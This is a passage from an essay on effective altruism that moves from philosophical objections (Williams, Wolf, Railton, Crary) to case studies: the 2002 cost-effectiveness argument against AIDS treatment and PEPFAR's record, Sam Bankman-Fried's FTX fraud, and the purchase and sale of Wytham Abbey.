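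A utilitarian can allow himself some of these things if they keep him cheerful and useful, much as Yudkowsky allows the lawyer her hour at the soup kitchen. Wolf replies that the utilitarian would still value them in the wrong way. Most people who grow roses love them for their beauty, but the utilitarian values them as a contribution to the general happiness and must be ready to give them up whenever something else would contribute more.

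Wolf claims that moral goodness isn't the only kind worth having, and that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She concedes that the happiness a more rounded life adds is "pathetically small" beside what a person could do for the sick and the starving. The philosopher Robert Adams objects in *Saints* (1984) that she misdescribes saints. He points out that St Francis was eccentric and that Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice. Real saints, he says, tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy.

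Even if Wolf's portrait is accurate, it describes few effective altruists. Someone who gives away a tenth of her income can still afford oboe lessons. Wolf's reasons for not giving everything are good, but they don't justify giving that tenth carelessly.

### Aiming at good results without calculating

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) tries to answer Williams without giving up consequentialism. He starts with two husbands. John looks after his wife, Anne, very well, and explains this by saying that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so. Anne might be hurt to hear it. Juan says that he looks after Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people, Juan answers that the world is better when couples can be like this, and that people who try to save the world alone burn out.

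Railton distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should try to work out, whenever they face a choice, which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is whichever would in fact do the most good, however the person arrives at it. Someone who accepts only the objective view may find that calculating gets in the way of doing good. Railton compares him to a tennis player who is so intent on winning that he plays badly, and who wins more once he learns to care about the game itself.

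Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He doesn't calculate the consequences of every choice, but he would change his life if he stopped believing it was morally defensible. When Linda is feeling low one week, Juan buys a ticket for an extra visit, although the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing. But a Juan who would have stayed at home and sent the cheque might be more cynical and self-centred, and so do less good over his whole life. The best character to have can therefore be one that sometimes leads a person to knowingly do less good than they could.

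Railton doesn't discuss George, but his argument fits the case. Scientists who can't bring themselves to work on weapons may do more good over their careers than scientists who can talk themselves into it. If so, a consequentialist could say that George is wrong to refuse and still be glad that he is the kind of man who refuses. Williams had already asked what the word "wrong" adds if we wouldn't want George to be any different. Railton could answer that calling the refusal wrong acknowledges that it leaves other people worse off, which is worth knowing even when nobody deserves blame.

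Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object to the terms on which Juan keeps up the relationship rather than to his thoughts. A husband who would leave if he could do more good elsewhere is there on unusual terms. Railton argues in Juan's defence that nearly all commitments depend on something, and that a wife may not mind if her husband's commitment depends on the commitment being decent. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes another reply. Concern for everyone's good can consist of concern for each person, so a utilitarian can want Linda to be happy for her own sake.

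On Railton's view, donors need not weigh up every coin they drop in a box. They can choose a charity once a year and otherwise follow their impulses. But Juan's instincts work well because Linda tells him when he gets something wrong. A donor to a distant village gets no such correction, so her instincts may never improve. Railton's argument supports whichever habits lead to good results, and giving to whatever is most touching is probably not one of them.

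### Taking the harmful job and giving away the salary

Effective altruists have faced George's choice in real life. MacAskill and 80,000 Hours became known for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Sam Bankman-Fried became the movement's most famous donor this way. Some of the best-paid jobs may do harm. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post, argued that if a person turns down such a job, somebody else will usually take it, so she adds much less harm by taking it than the job itself does.

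Suppose a job in a bank does $100,000 worth of harm a year, whoever holds it, so a woman who takes it adds no harm. If she gives away $40,000 a year and malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, she saves ten lives a year that the next candidate probably wouldn't have saved. The older chemist reasons in the same way, except that George would do good by working slowly and the banker does it by donating.

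MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) defends earning to give. He limits his claim to which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and allows that people may not be obliged to make too great a personal sacrifice. He says the argument isn't only for consequentialists, since any moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle what else counts. If George's conviction matters only because violating it would be a personal sacrifice, the argument assumes the view Williams opposes.

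The claim about replacement is also too simple, as Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, showed in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). Comparing a worker only with her immediate replacement ignores what he does if she takes the job. He takes another job, displacing somebody else, who takes another, and so on.

If George accepts the job, the zealous chemist still needs work, and with his training and enthusiasm he may well find it in another weapons laboratory. Weapons research slows down overall only if, after everyone displaced has found other work, less talent and zeal goes into it than before. Williams's story and the older man's argument for taking the job both leave this out.

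80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises people to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them, and says that anyone who fits a job well is probably not very replaceable. This weakens the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because a talented banker may do more harm than the next candidate would have. A later article, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, considers finance, working in a factory farm to make conditions less bad, and joining a dangerous biotechnology laboratory to blow the whistle. It concludes that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is nearly always a mistake.

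Even when the calculation is correct, this reasoning can encourage people to weigh their own good and harm in a way that flatters them. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre observes that a banker can feel wholly responsible for the good her donations do, while she shares responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the industry. The post quotes a man named Allen, who says he worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage, he answered, "More than they have ever made."

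The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made an objection closer to Williams's in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of MacAskill's book. As Jeff McMahan reports in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, she thinks people should not deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". Her objection applies to the banker, but not to a surgeon or software engineer who does harmless work and gives away half the pay. The banker's reply that "someone else would have done it" cannot be a complete answer, because a hired killer could often say the same.

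### Can an impartial observer see what matters?

The moral philosopher Alice Crary thinks effective altruists have answered the wrong objection. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), she says they read Williams as telling people to protect their integrity even if that means doing wrong, and so dismiss his followers as self-indulgent. She objects instead that effective altruists' impartial standpoint prevents them from recognising what is good.

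Crary draws on a group of women who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War, among them Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. On their view, as she develops it, values are part of the world, but only a person with the right sensitivities can see them, much as it takes some kindness to notice that a remark has humiliated someone. Acting well means responding justly to the situation, sometimes by improving people's welfare and sometimes by giving them what they are owed. When someone rightly gives people their due and welfare is lower as a result, Crary denies that the outcome is morally worse. There is therefore no single scale for finding the "most good", and an observer who tries to judge from no particular standpoint lacks the virtues needed to see this.

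Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities. Of the nine it recommended in 2019, at least eight dealt with farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought to improve conditions within industrial farming. She thinks such ratings undervalue animal sanctuaries, activists in poorer countries who resist the spread of factory farms, and vegan groups that work through churches and markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States.

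The best reply is that being impartial about whose interests count does not require being detached when finding out what those interests are. UNICEF's evaluators needed some sensitivity to understand why women in Mozambique were embarrassed to push a merry-go-round beside a public road. They learned the reason by talking to the women, and could then give their embarrassment the same weight as anyone else's. Sensitive people also make mistakes that sensitivity alone can't correct. The Cambridge-Somerville counsellors knew their boys well and cared about them for years, but could not see that the programme was failing.

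Crary herself relies on predictions about results. She says that better conditions on factory farms might hasten the end of the industry or help it to survive, and that only people who understand the economic forces behind it have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective". That gives evaluators a reason to learn more about economics and politics, but not to stop comparing programmes. She also accepts that it is often right to aim at other people's welfare. A kind person who wants to prevent blindness and can pay for only one of two programmes has good reason to ask which prevents more.

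The reply works less well where people are owed something. The Zambian villagers who lost their hand pumps without proper consultation would have had a complaint even if the PlayPump had delivered more water. An evaluator could count consultation as a benefit and give it a weight, but someone would first have to recognize that the villagers had a right to be consulted.

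## AIDS treatment: when cost-effectiveness analysis advised against it

Around 2000, AIDS activists also argued from what people are owed, saying that anyone with HIV had a right to the drugs that could keep them alive. Many health economists thought that paying for treatment would lead to more deaths, because the same money could save far more people in Africa by preventing infections. The American government paid for the drugs anyway, and they have since kept millions of people alive. This is a strong case against choosing aid programs by cost-effectiveness.

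### Twenty-eight to one

In 2002 about 28 million Africans had HIV. Doctors in rich countries were controlling the virus with combinations of three antiretroviral drugs, a treatment then called HAART, but few Africans could get it. That May, Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn published *HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa* (2002) in *The Lancet*. They calculated that prevention was at least 28 times as cost-effective as HAART.

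UCSF (2002), the Californian university where Marseille and Kahn worked, explained the ratio. For treatment they took $350, the lowest price at which the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a year's supply of the drugs. They added nothing for doctors, clinics or tests, assumed that patients would never miss a dose, and arrived at $350 per DALY. In effect, a year of pills bought one year of healthy life. For prevention they averaged six programmes. These were safe blood for transfusions, drugs that stop mothers infecting their babies, voluntary testing and counselling, female condoms for sex workers, and treatment of other sexually transmitted infections, both among sex workers and in the general population. (Such infections make HIV easier to catch and to pass on.) The average cost was $12.50 per DALY:

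$350 ÷ $12.50 = 28

With $1 million, a donor could avert 80,000 DALYs through prevention or fewer than 3,000 through treatment. Marseille and his two colleagues therefore wanted the next large increase in AIDS funding to go mainly to prevention and cheaper kinds of care, with HAART money going mostly to demonstration projects. Marseille said a dime a day from every American would pay for prevention and a good deal of treatment. But commitments to the new Global Fund, which pools donors' money against AIDS, came to a fifth of what the work needed each year, so he thought donors had to choose between them.

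UPI's *AIDS prevention touted over treatment* (2002) quoted Vincent Idemyor, a clinical pharmacologist, who took the paper to imply that more than 25 million infected Africans "should die". That was unfair, because when there is too little money, any choice leaves some people to die, and the people whom prevention would save were as real as the patients, even if nobody could name them. Helene Gayle, who ran the Gates Foundation's AIDS work, told UPI that "some of what we do, we do because it's the right thing". Effective altruists tend to be wary of that reason, since people can give it for almost anything they already want to do.

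Peter Piot, head of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, and colleagues at the World Bank and the World Health Organization made a better objection. In *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic*, a letter to the journal that MSF reprinted, they pointed out that neither prices nor budgets were fixed. Two years earlier the ratio had been more than 200 to 1, and they expected it to keep falling, partly because buying more drugs would attract more manufacturers. They also listed benefits that a count of patients' healthy years leaves out, such as children keeping their parents.

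### Starting with a goal

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS, mainly in Africa, and to put two million people on treatment. The programme became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). The economist Justin Sandefur recounts its history in the Center for Global Development's *How Economists got Africa’s AIDS Epidemic Wrong* and at greater length in Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Bush's staff wanted to set a health target and then work out what it would cost, whereas officials normally start with the money available and ask what it will buy. Supporters as different as the singer Bono and the conservative senator Jesse Helms argued for the plan on moral grounds.

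The planners did consider evidence other than cost-effectiveness analysis. Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, interviewed some of them years later. They remembered testimony from people who had treated patients at reasonable cost in places like Haiti and Uganda. They also remembered seeing the drugs restore dying people to health, which several called "the Lazarus effect".

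The PlayPump's backers were also won over by what they saw, but a film of children on a merry-go-round does not show how much water anyone gets. A patient's recovery is the outcome that AIDS treatment aims for, and doctors knew that without treatment the patient would almost certainly have died.

Economists went on objecting. In 2005 Emily Oster wrote in *Forbes* that "treating HIV doesn't pay" and that the same dollars would save more lives through prevention. A year later, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* ranked antiretroviral treatment 45th of 60 ways to fight the biggest killers. (This was the same edition whose figure for deworming was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred.)

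PEPFAR grew regardless. KFF, an American health policy institute, reports in its fact sheet *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) that Congress has given the program a total of more than $130 billion, and that it supported treatment for 20.6 million people in 2024. UNAIDS reports in *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) that 32.1 million people worldwide are now on treatment.

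### Counting the lives

PEPFAR reports having saved 26 million lives. When the figure was 20 million, Pablo (2022) complained in an EA Forum post, *How many lives has the U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief*, that the programme's page gave no source for it. *PEPFAR Saved 1.2M Lives Since Inception* (Francis, 2009) reported a much lower outside estimate, but it covered only the first years, when fewer people were on treatment.

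Researchers can't run a randomised trial of a programme like this, so they compare countries. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR’s Impact* used a method called difference-in-difference:

*effect = (change in death rate in PEPFAR countries) − (change in death rate in comparison countries)*

*Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026) reports that PEPFAR's spending was associated with significantly lower mortality from all causes between 2004 and 2018. The study counted all deaths because estimates of HIV deaths come from models that already assume treatment works, so using them would have meant assuming part of the answer. A weakness of the method is that the United States did not choose countries at random. It favoured places with severe epidemics, where deaths might have peaked and fallen somewhat without help.

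The programme's own figures give a rough price:

$130 billion ÷ 26 million ≈ $5,000 per life saved

Dividing the $130 billion spent by the number of lives PEPFAR reports saving gives about $5,000 per life, close to GiveWell's $3,700 to $4,100 for malaria nets. If PEPFAR saved half as many lives as it reports, the cost is $10,000 per life. The $130 billion also includes American payments to the Global Fund, which fights tuberculosis and malaria as well as AIDS. On these numbers PEPFAR was an excellent use of money, though they don't show that it was the best one available.

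### What the economists got wrong

Sandefur argues that the economists treated prices as fixed even though they were falling fast. By his figures, a year of triple therapy cost about $20,000 in 1997, $300 when Bush made his speech, and $150 by 2006.

Cheaper drugs do not overturn the 2002 ranking, however. Using $150 in the original calculation still leaves prevention ahead by 12 to 1. Drugs also turned out to be a small part of the cost of treatment. *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention* (Kahn, Marseille and colleagues, 2011) put the full cost at about $600 a year, when the recommended drugs could cost as little as $169. A home-based programme in rural Uganda cost $597 per DALY, well above the $350 that Marseille and Kahn had assumed in 2002.

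The evidence for prevention was also weaker than it looked. Oster had relied on a Tanzanian trial in which better treatment of other sexually transmitted infections cut new HIV infections by 40 per cent. A 2019 review of nine such trials found that only the Tanzanian one had reduced new HIV infections. Two of the six programmes in the 2002 average treated sexually transmitted infections other than HIV.

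Other kinds of prevention still looked cost-effective. Kahn and colleagues estimate that peer education for sex workers cost $68 to $79 per infection averted. They also estimate that each averted infection saves about seven DALYs, which makes the cost roughly $10 per DALY. But a country has a limited number of sex workers to reach and a limited amount of blood to screen. Lessons in schools cost $1,350 to $13,326 per infection averted, or about $190 to $1,900 per DALY. An average of $12.50 is therefore a poor guide to what the next million dollars will buy once the cheapest programmes are fully funded.

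The biggest omission was the effect of treatment on transmission. Research in Uganda suggested as early as 2000 that people with little virus in their blood rarely pass it on. By 2011 several studies had found that treatment cut transmission by about 92 per cent, and a randomised trial had found a 96 per cent reduction.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Kahn and colleagues estimate that a year of treatment averts 0.75 DALYs in the patient. At $600 a year, that is $800 per DALY. Now suppose, for illustration, that an untreated person infects one other person every ten years. Treatment then prevents 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092 infections a year, and each of those would have cost the health service at least $6,000 in lifetime treatment:

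health gained: 0.75 + (0.092 × 7) ≈ 1.4 DALYs

net cost: $600 − (0.092 × $6,000) ≈ $50

The estimated cost falls from $800 to about $35 per DALY. The actual drop would be smaller, because the savings arrive years later and because people pass on much of the virus in the first months of infection, before clinics find them. The savings also depend on the health service's promise to treat everyone who becomes infected. If it would have left the newly infected person without antiretrovirals, it saves only about half as much, and the cost is around $230 per DALY.

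Kahn and colleagues built a much fuller model for South Africa. It projected that starting treatment earlier in the illness would pay for itself within two years, mostly through lower hospital costs, and save $4 billion over forty years. The model assumed, optimistically, that 90 per cent of adults would take an HIV test every year and that clinics would run as well as the best ones did. Even so, two of the three men who had advised against mass treatment in 2002 were now using the same method to argue for more treatment.

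The new calculations also strengthen the case for prevention, since averting an infection for $70 saves $6,000 in later treatment. The economists were right that the cheapest proven prevention was the best use of money, but wrong that treatment should wait for it.

Sandefur also thinks the economists were wrong to assume a fixed budget. Adjusted for inflation, American foreign aid had stayed near $20 billion a year for half a century, but by the end of Bush's presidency it was about $35 billion. Reconstruction in Iraq accounted for part of the rise, but PEPFAR also raised new money, and without it the federal budget may realistically have just been slightly smaller. Some of his colleagues disagreed in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?* They noted that $5 billion of the original $15 billion was not new, and that nobody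 can show that only AIDS drugs could have secured the rest. Malaria prevention and childhood vaccines were also ready to expand.

Sandefur is probably right about most of the money, but his point applies to people who advise presidents, not to a donor with a fixed $100 to give away.

### The cuts of 2025

Budgets can also shrink. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered programmes to stop work. A waiver then let PEPFAR continue services the administration defined as life-saving, chiefly treatment, testing and preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The administration also cancelled many awards and dissolved USAID, which had carried out more of PEPFAR's work than any other agency.

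UNAIDS (2025) projected 4.2 million additional deaths by 2029 if everything PEPFAR supported stopped for good, which did not happen. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) compares data from July to September 2025 with data from the same months of 2024. PrEP, in the last row, is medicine that uninfected people take to avoid catching HIV.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
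|---|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | stable |
| People starting treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| HIV tests | 23.7 million | 19.6 million | −17% |
| Positive tests | 449,800 | 380,200 | −15% |
| People starting PrEP | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |

The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program* reports that the State Department called the fall in positive tests a sign of progress and said that over 3 million patients had moved to their own governments' programmes. But about 1.9 per cent of tests were positive in both years. If infections had become rarer, that share should have fallen too, unless clinics were concentrating on people at higher risk. The simpler explanation is that clinics tested fewer people and so found fewer infections.

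In March 2025, researchers at the Center for Global Development estimated that the cuts might cause about 200,000 deaths a year, by multiplying the lost money by the lives saved per dollar. They now expect far fewer. Like the 2002 paper, the first estimate assumed that everyone else's behaviour would stay the same, but the American government protected treatment and other funders could step in. The true toll may never be clear. Health Policy Watch's *The HIV Deaths Nobody Can Count* gives the modelled number of AIDS deaths in 2025 as 570,000, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000, which is wide enough to hide many extra deaths.

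Prevention declined the most. PrEP use among sex workers fell by 59 per cent in the countries that report to UNAIDS, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026). Governments find it harder to take pills away from patients who will soon die without them than to drop programmes for people who may become infected later. Marseille and his colleagues warned about this preference in 2002. The drop in prevention could cause many deaths, but most of them would come years from now.

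Congress still gave PEPFAR $6 billion for 2026. The administration is replacing the old programme with five-year agreements. Under these, the United States will pay in 2026 for all the drugs and front-line health workers it now funds, and for less of them in later years. Drug prices are also still changing, and UNAIDS expects generic versions of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, to cost $40 a year from 2027 in eligible poorer countries.

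### Who changes the prices

The case fits a broader complaint about effective altruism, often called the institutional critique. In the London Review of Books, Srinivasan argued that the movement treats the world as "a given" in which individuals make careful, piecemeal interventions, and that it doesn't try to understand how power works, "except to better align itself with it". Gabriel discusses a similar worry about whether the movement can bring about systemic change. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein has objected that it casts donors as rescuers and overlooks what poor people do for themselves.

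Effective altruism did not yet exist as a movement when the 2002 advice appeared, but its methods come from the same health economics. Srinivasan illustrates MacAskill's approach with one of his own comparisons, in which AIDS drugs for a 40-year-old yield 6.5 years of healthy life and curing a blind 20-year-old yields 30. Like the 2002 paper, the comparison leaves out everyone the AIDS patient might infect.

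The critics are right about who brought prices down. From 1995, World Trade Organization rules required members to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. Sandefur, drawing on a history by Tamara Mann Tweel, gives most of the credit for cheap antiretrovirals to activists, officials and manufacturers in India, Brazil and Thailand, who created a market for generic copies. Most of the fight over generics took place before PEPFAR, and the $350 price in the 2002 paper was one of its results. Yet a ranking of health programmes does not include campaigns against drug patents.

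Such rankings can also do political harm. *The impact of reduced drug prices on the cost-effectiveness of HAART*, a study of South Africa, noted that published results favouring prevention gave some support to the government's apparent reluctance to provide the drugs quickly. A ministry can use weak figures as an excuse not to pay, much as Exley's participants did.

Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis reply that the method was sound and the inputs were wrong. Sandefur's colleagues say that analysts could have modelled falling prices for both AIDS drugs and the alternatives. Pneumococcal vaccines later became 43 per cent cheaper and hepatitis C treatment 90 per cent cheaper. Since nobody did this analysis before launching PEPFAR, they conclude that if it was the best choice, the people who made it "got lucky". Later work by Kahn and Marseille supports them, because better inputs changed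 the answer. But analysts can only enter the inputs that occur to them, and in 2002 Piot and the campaigners were the ones who thought to ask where prices were going.

Effective altruists can also try to estimate the value of political change. Suppose a campaign costs $20 million and might cut the price of a year's drugs from $350 to $150 for two million patients. Success would save $400 million a year, so the campaign is worth funding if it has better than a 5 per cent chance of bringing the lower price forward by a year. MacAskill made a similar estimate for a student thinking of entering politics, putting her chance of becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty and the expected value of her trying at £8 million.

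Srinivasan accepts that the movement could in principle support even a revolution, but she thinks that calculation becomes less useful as the figures become less certain, and that people then fall back on common sense. She has a point, since nobody in 1998 could have said whether the campaign's chance of success was 1 per cent or 50. Still, calculation helps by showing that even a small chance would have been enough. Open Philanthropy seems to have drawn this lesson, because it cited PEPFAR's record in 2022 when it announced a new hire to work on foreign aid advocacy. This does not answer Rubenstein, though. Many of the people who fought for cheaper drugs had HIV themselves, and they did not need a donor's estimate to know that the fight was worthwhile.

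Measurement still matters to anyone who admires PEPFAR, because people know it worked from researchers comparing death rates and clinics counting patients. That knowledge is now at risk, since the administration took PEPFAR's public data offline for a time in early 2025 and has published programme results for only one quarter of that year.

PEPFAR's success also doesn't show that moral conviction is a reliable guide. Bush made his case for invading Iraq in the same speech that announced PEPFAR. The law that created the programme called for a third of its prevention money to go to teaching abstinence until marriage, and a later review found that this approach did little to change behaviour and kept useful information from people. Three years after the law passed, the same government pledged $10 million for PlayPumps.

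Sandefur says that economists got PEPFAR wrong "analytically, not emotionally". He retells a story about Paul Farmer, a doctor who treated the poor in Haiti and helped to persuade the White House to launch PEPFAR. A boy named John was dying of a rare cancer, and his only hope was an $18,500 flight to Boston followed by $100,000 of treatment. Asked how he would justify it, Farmer said that the boy's mother had brought him in and that they were doing everything they could. At GiveWell's current estimates, the same money would save about 30 children from malaria. Sandefur says that everyone wants to be Farmer, but that the story offers few criteria for the next decision. Farmer had hesitated for days before sending John, and his charity didn't fly all its patients to Boston.

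## FTX and Wytham Abbey: effective altruists judged by their own warning

People admire Paul Farmer for doing all he could for one boy without working out what else the money might buy. Effective altruists tend to admire people who do that calculation, so among them, talk of cost-effectiveness can improve someone's reputation or self-image as a gift to Make-A-Wish does elsewhere. The movement's most famous donor committed a huge fraud, and a charity at its centre bought a manor house near Oxford. Both episodes test whether the movement has heeded its own warning.

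### The donor

Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT when MacAskill told him about earning to give. He took a job at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research, and in 2019 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, to improve humanity's long-term prospects, for example by reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics. By that autumn the fund had committed about $160 million, and The Defiant's *SBF Rues FTX Bankruptcy Filing As Screws Tighten* puts the whole foundation's reported giving at almost $200 million.

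FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, the trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Together they were more than 50 times what the foundation had given away. Customers have since recovered most of their money through the bankruptcy, but the judge refused to credit Bankman-Fried for that. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda and, in the appeals court's words, used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later paid the bankruptcy estate about $27 million, everything it had received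 from FTX in 2022.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and he is serving 25 years. On appeal he argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid people in full. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the reply that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". The court upheld the conviction in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he petitioned the Supreme Court. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gave 16 November as the government's deadline to respond.

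### Cynic or maximiser?

Days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper of Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective altruism, questioned Bankman-Fried in Twitter messages. He had told her some months earlier that people should not do unethical things for a greater good. When she reminded him, he said this was "not true, not really", according to Uproxx. Asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, he answered "yeah". CoinMarketCap's *Sam Bankman-Fried Trashes Regulators, Ethics and the Last Shreds of His Reputation* reports that Piper then remarked that he had been good at talking about ethics for a man who saw it as a game. He replied that he'd had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent".

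This reads like a confession that he donated to look good. But EA Forum readers discussing *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* pointed out that "the ethics stuff" came up in an exchange about the rule against doing wrong for a good end. He may have been admitting that he never believed in the rule, while still believing in the end. Others thought he was simply incompetent, since he also told Piper that each decision had seemed fine on its own.

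Bankman-Fried later claimed he had thought the messages were private, which would make them better evidence if true. Piper replied in the forum discussion that he knew she was a journalist covering him, and that he had answered an email from her Vox address in which she said she was writing about the conversation. She thought he expected friendly coverage. White warned in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that he was talking to everyone solely to stay out of jail. Two weeks later Bankman-Fried backed away from much of what he had told Piper.

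What he said before he needed excuses is more useful. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, recorded in early 2022, he praised the power of "putting numbers on things" even when the numbers leave a great deal out. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Would he keep playing, double or nothing? He was willing, provided that the second earth really added as much value as the first. After *n* rounds:

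*expected value = (0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ earths*

*chance that anything is left = 0.51ⁿ*

Ten rounds yield 1.22 earths on average, so someone who maximises expected value should play them, even though the chance that anybody survives all ten is about one in 840.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit into that view. She had a motive to please the prosecutors, but her account matches what he had told Cowen while he was rich and respected. She also testified that he thought a modest Toyota was better for his image than a luxury company car.

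On this evidence, Bankman-Fried probably sincerely wanted to do as much good as possible and also cultivated his image with care. These motives are easily compatible. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people care what onlookers infer about them, and Bankman-Fried's onlookers, unlike most, were impressed by a young man who drove a cheap car and talked in probabilities.

The people who took Sam Bankman-Fried's money also had a reason not to look closely. Checking on him could have lost them their largest new source of funds, much as players in the ignorance experiments could lose a dollar by clicking a button. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about his conduct years earlier. But professional investors also missed the fraud, even though they had billions of their own at stake. Britain's Charity Commission ended its inquiry into Effective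 Ventures in 2024, finding that the charity's governance had weaknesses and that its trustees had tried to correct them.

### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house dating from 1480, for a little under £15 million in April 2022. None of the money came from FTX. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run the house as a conference venue, as part of its work on building a community concerned with global catastrophic risks.

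The researcher who proposed the purchase had been impressed by Oberwolfach, a German centre where mathematicians can think while other people handle the logistics. He calculated that the house would cost somewhat more or somewhat less than hiring venues, depending on how many events it hosted, which he couldn't know in advance. He mainly hoped it would lead to valuable workshops that would not otherwise take place. Two other houses cost about £6 million and £9 million but needed millions more in repairs. He reasoned that the experiment was cheaper than it looked, since the charity would still own the building. He had worried about how the purchase would look, but thought it better to be guided by whether it would do good.

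The purchase became a public scandal in December 2022, a month after FTX failed. Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists. One observed that the explanation for the purchase would have read the same if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. A defender suggested that a beautiful building helps people to think, and that one from 1480 might encourage them to think in terms of centuries. Another commenter replied that people use the same reasoning to defend every heartwarming charity that achieves little.

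That reply is fair, though it doesn't show that anyone acted from vanity. Universities and foundations run such venues, which may well be worth the cost. But the guests at Wytham came largely from the community that chose and paid for the house, whereas a donor who pays for Batkid is paying for someone else's benefit.

*Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* reported in spring 2024 that Effective Ventures would sell the venue. Max Daniel, who had evaluated it for Open Philanthropy, explained his reasoning in the comments. He considered the rent that events saved, the events that would not have happened elsewhere, and the better conversations a secluded house might produce, and judged that together they were worth clearly less to the funder than the running costs. The venue would have easily met the looser standard of early 2022, when FTX was promising vast sums.

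Alexander Berger, who leads Open Philanthropy, wrote that he regretted not objecting to the grant and had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy. A critic of the sale, by contrast, complained that the funder was now protecting its reputation at the expense of results, like the ordinary charities the movement looks down on. Daniel answered that publicity was among his ten most important considerations but not the top three. His account is detailed enough to be credible, and he admitted that bad publicity might have tipped a closer decision.

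The sale went through in November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million, about 40 per cent of what the house had cost, so owning the building had protected much less of the money than its proposer expected. The loss of roughly £9 million is about $12 million. At GiveWell's figure for nets across Congo, that would save some 2,900 lives:

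$12,000,000 ÷ $4,100 ≈ 2,900

This applies Singer's Batkid calculation to effective altruists. They can reply that the money came from a budget for preventing catastrophes, not for malaria, and that the house hosted useful events for two years, but a Make-A-Wish donor could say much the same about her own budget.

The procedure for reviewing Wytham Abbey was better than the decision to buy it. Open Philanthropy had agreed beforehand with Effective Ventures that the house would be sold if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, and it then evaluated the house and asked for the sale. The PlayPump's backers set themselves no such condition. According to the announcement, the proceeds would go to "high-impact charities". Its writer later added that some would cover Effective Ventures' own costs, since he considered it such a charity.

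### Causes whose results nobody can see yet

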